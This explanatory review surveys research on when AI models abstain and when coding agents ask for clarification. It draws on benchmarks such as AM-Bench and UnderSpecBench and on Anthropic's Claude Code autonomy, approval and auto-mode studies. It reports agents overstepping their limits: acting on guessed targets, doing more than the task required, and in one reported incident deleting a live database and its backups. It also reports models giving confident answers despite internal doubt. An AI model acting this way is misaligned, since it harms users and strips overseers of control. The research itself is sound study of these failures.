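Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, including in mathematics and science, where such training improves accuracy. Letting one of the reasoning models reason at greater length made its answers to solvable problems more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

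The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In such cases, the model must also act on the uncertainty it detects, so better detection alone would not be enough. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with few additional unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

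The comparison covers only two pairs of models, all now old. The automatic judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. So the 24 percent figure is not a good estimate for current systems, although more recent tests also find that models guess too readily.

### Why grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of models' tendency to guess when unsure on how developers grade them. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with even a 1 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, which beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

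Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" still earns 0. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent confident. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust how readily it guesses.

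*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tests this with newer models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were given 4,326 obscure factual questions, which test only for missing facts. Stating a penalty of 1 for wrong answers raised every model's score under that penalty, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

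In the same study, models made fewer errors when they answered each question twice and abstained if they judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy grading, this check lowered all four models' scores. GPT-5's score fell from 0.49 to 0.42 because the check also removed some correct answers. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who selects models by accuracy would therefore reject a change that makes the model more reliable.

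The argument identifies a test-taker's best strategy but does not measure how much grading has shaped any particular model. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some more direct evidence from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. On questions that lacked necessary context, though, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model learned from example responses, possibly because few of the examples involved missing context.

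### Agents with incomplete instructions

An agent that guesses may do more damage than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported incident in which an agent at the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups while working on a task in a test environment. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the system.

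*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) measured how agents deal with such gaps. It used 48 computer tasks, each with a complete version and six versions that left the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete version is a request for the number of lines in a file, and its ambiguous counterpart is a request for a suitable summary. Huang and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking the intended constraints.

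| What the instructions left unclear | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

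Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as having failed. In the last column, Huang and colleagues correct for this by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average success rate on the complete version of the task. For example, suppose a system succeeds 76 percent of the time with full instructions. If it asks a question in a quarter of its runs and all of those runs fail, the correction adds 19 percentage points to its success rate.

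Answers would have recovered about 38 percent of the lost success when the goal was missing, but only about 7 percent when constraints were ambiguous, because the agents seldom asked in that case. Unclear constraints rarely stop an agent from finishing, so it can complete the task while violating the user's wishes. The zero in the last row comes from a strict measure, which also counts violations of rules that nobody had told the agent. It still shows that finishing a task is not evidence that the agent understood the task's limits.

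The two GPT models did best on tasks with complete instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of incomplete runs on average, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses.

### Ambiguity, danger and the decision to ask

UnderSpecBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, varies uncertainty separately from danger. Its 69 tasks involve routine work on software systems, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each task has 32 wordings that vary how clearly the user states the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly through a shared system. The missing information is therefore mostly about what the user meant. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

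An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

| Harness and model | Asked | Acted safely | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

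These are shares of all runs. In the runs where the agent acted, it overstepped between 56 and 68 percent of the time. DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked. It had more safe successes and more oversteps than any other model, so a benchmark that counted only successes would rank it first.

Asking more often did not always prevent harm. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode but overstepped about equally often in both. In Codex, it completed fewer tasks safely and less often stopped after only a plan or a dry run, so the extra questions seem to have replaced those outcomes rather than the overstepping.

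The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but still not often enough. They tended to choose a plausible target and act on it. Among runs in which an agent acted, the share that were safe fell from 68 percent with a precisely named target to 9 percent with the vaguest description.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread irreversibly (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). An agent following the cost threshold for consulting a mentor would have asked much more often in the dangerous cases. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas danger alone does not point to a missing fact.

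The result is limited because only the wording of the instruction conveyed the danger, the danger had only two levels, and two of the three models were small 2025 models. Still, the effect was close to zero in all five configurations.

The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, running 100 sessions per model and providing a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through its actions, and Claude's came 50 percent of the way through. That may be soon enough to correct a draft report, but too late if the agent has already sent an email to a customer.

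### Teaching agents when to ask

Training can reward useful questions only if someone answers them. In an environment like AM-Bench's, where questions get no reply, an agent trained to finish tasks would learn that asking wastes time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents in a more suitable setup. The researchers removed details from half the tasks, so an instruction to put a mug in a particular place became "put a mug somewhere", or a shopping request lost the word "leather". If the agent asked for clarification on one of these, it received the full instruction and continued. The other half of the tasks needed no question, which reveals whether an agent asks every time.

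Ji and colleagues recommend rewarding models for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when it is clear, with a higher standard for actions that are broad or irreversible. They also recommend giving every harness a dedicated tool for asking the user. They did not test these proposals. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest adding more questions with missing context to the examples models learn from.

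Developers' stated policies only partly settle when a model should ask. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI specifies only that a correct answer is better than no answer and that no answer is better than a wrong one. Error penalties of 1 and 9 both fit that ranking, but a model that is 60 percent sure should answer under the first and abstain under the second. For an irreversible action, the size of the penalty matters most. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and encourages other developers to do the same. That covers ambiguity, but a clear instruction can also have irreversible consequences that the user has not foreseen.

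### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its uncertainty. But complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent that asked at random, with the same chance at each decision, would show a similar pattern.

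Agents stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops. Of the recorded reasons, this is the closest to asking what people value, though many of these choices are probably technical. Another 21 percent of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12 percent were to request passwords or other access, and 11 percent were to get approval before acting.

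People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages. More experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent of turns. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for problems.

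These records contain the questions the agent asked, but not the ones it should have asked. If 100 of 1,000 tasks need a question and the agent asks on 100 tasks, its question rate is 10 percent whether it chose all the right tasks or none of them. Interruptions provide a partial check, since 32 percent of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which the agent might have requested. But users can interrupt only after noticing a problem. To estimate how often the agent failed to ask when it should have, researchers would have to examine a sample of turns without questions and find out what the user had wanted.

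Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also classified the data, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, about 0.8 percent (about 8,000 actions) appeared irreversible, though some of these may have been simulated.

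### Approval without attention

Asking more often doesn't necessarily catch more mistakes, because people don't always read the questions carefully. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of these requests.

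Most commands are safe, so even an attentive person would approve most of them, and a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. A better test is to include dangerous commands and see whether people stop them. The blog Hyrax reports that in such a test by Anthropic, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They caught roughly 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89 percent, and its rate did not decline.

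In August 2026 Anthropic made this classifier the default for most plans, in place of manual approval. The company has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, but the difference in the test is very large. The classifier still missed 116 of the commands and, like any learned system, may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of danger.

These figures weaken the case for relying on a mentor, because every unnecessary question can make the mentor's answers to necessary ones less useful. In the earlier example of a million-point catastrophe, the threshold for asking was a risk of 5 in a million. That threshold rises to about 37 in a million if the mentor catches only 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, and to 100 in a million if the mentor catches 5 percent.

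The type of question an agent asks may matter as much as the number of questions. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run a command. Plans may be wrong more often, but people probably also read them more carefully. A single command may be hard to judge without knowing what comes next, whereas a plan lays out the intended steps while the user can still change them.

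Ji and colleagues recommend a further safeguard that does not depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. The operating system could intercept destructive operations, such as deleting many files or changing a live service, and either block them or require outside confirmation. The danger of an action would then affect whether it went ahead, which it did not in their experiments. The safeguard works only for operations that someone has already identified as dangerous, and if it requests confirmation too often, people will start approving those requests without reading them, too.
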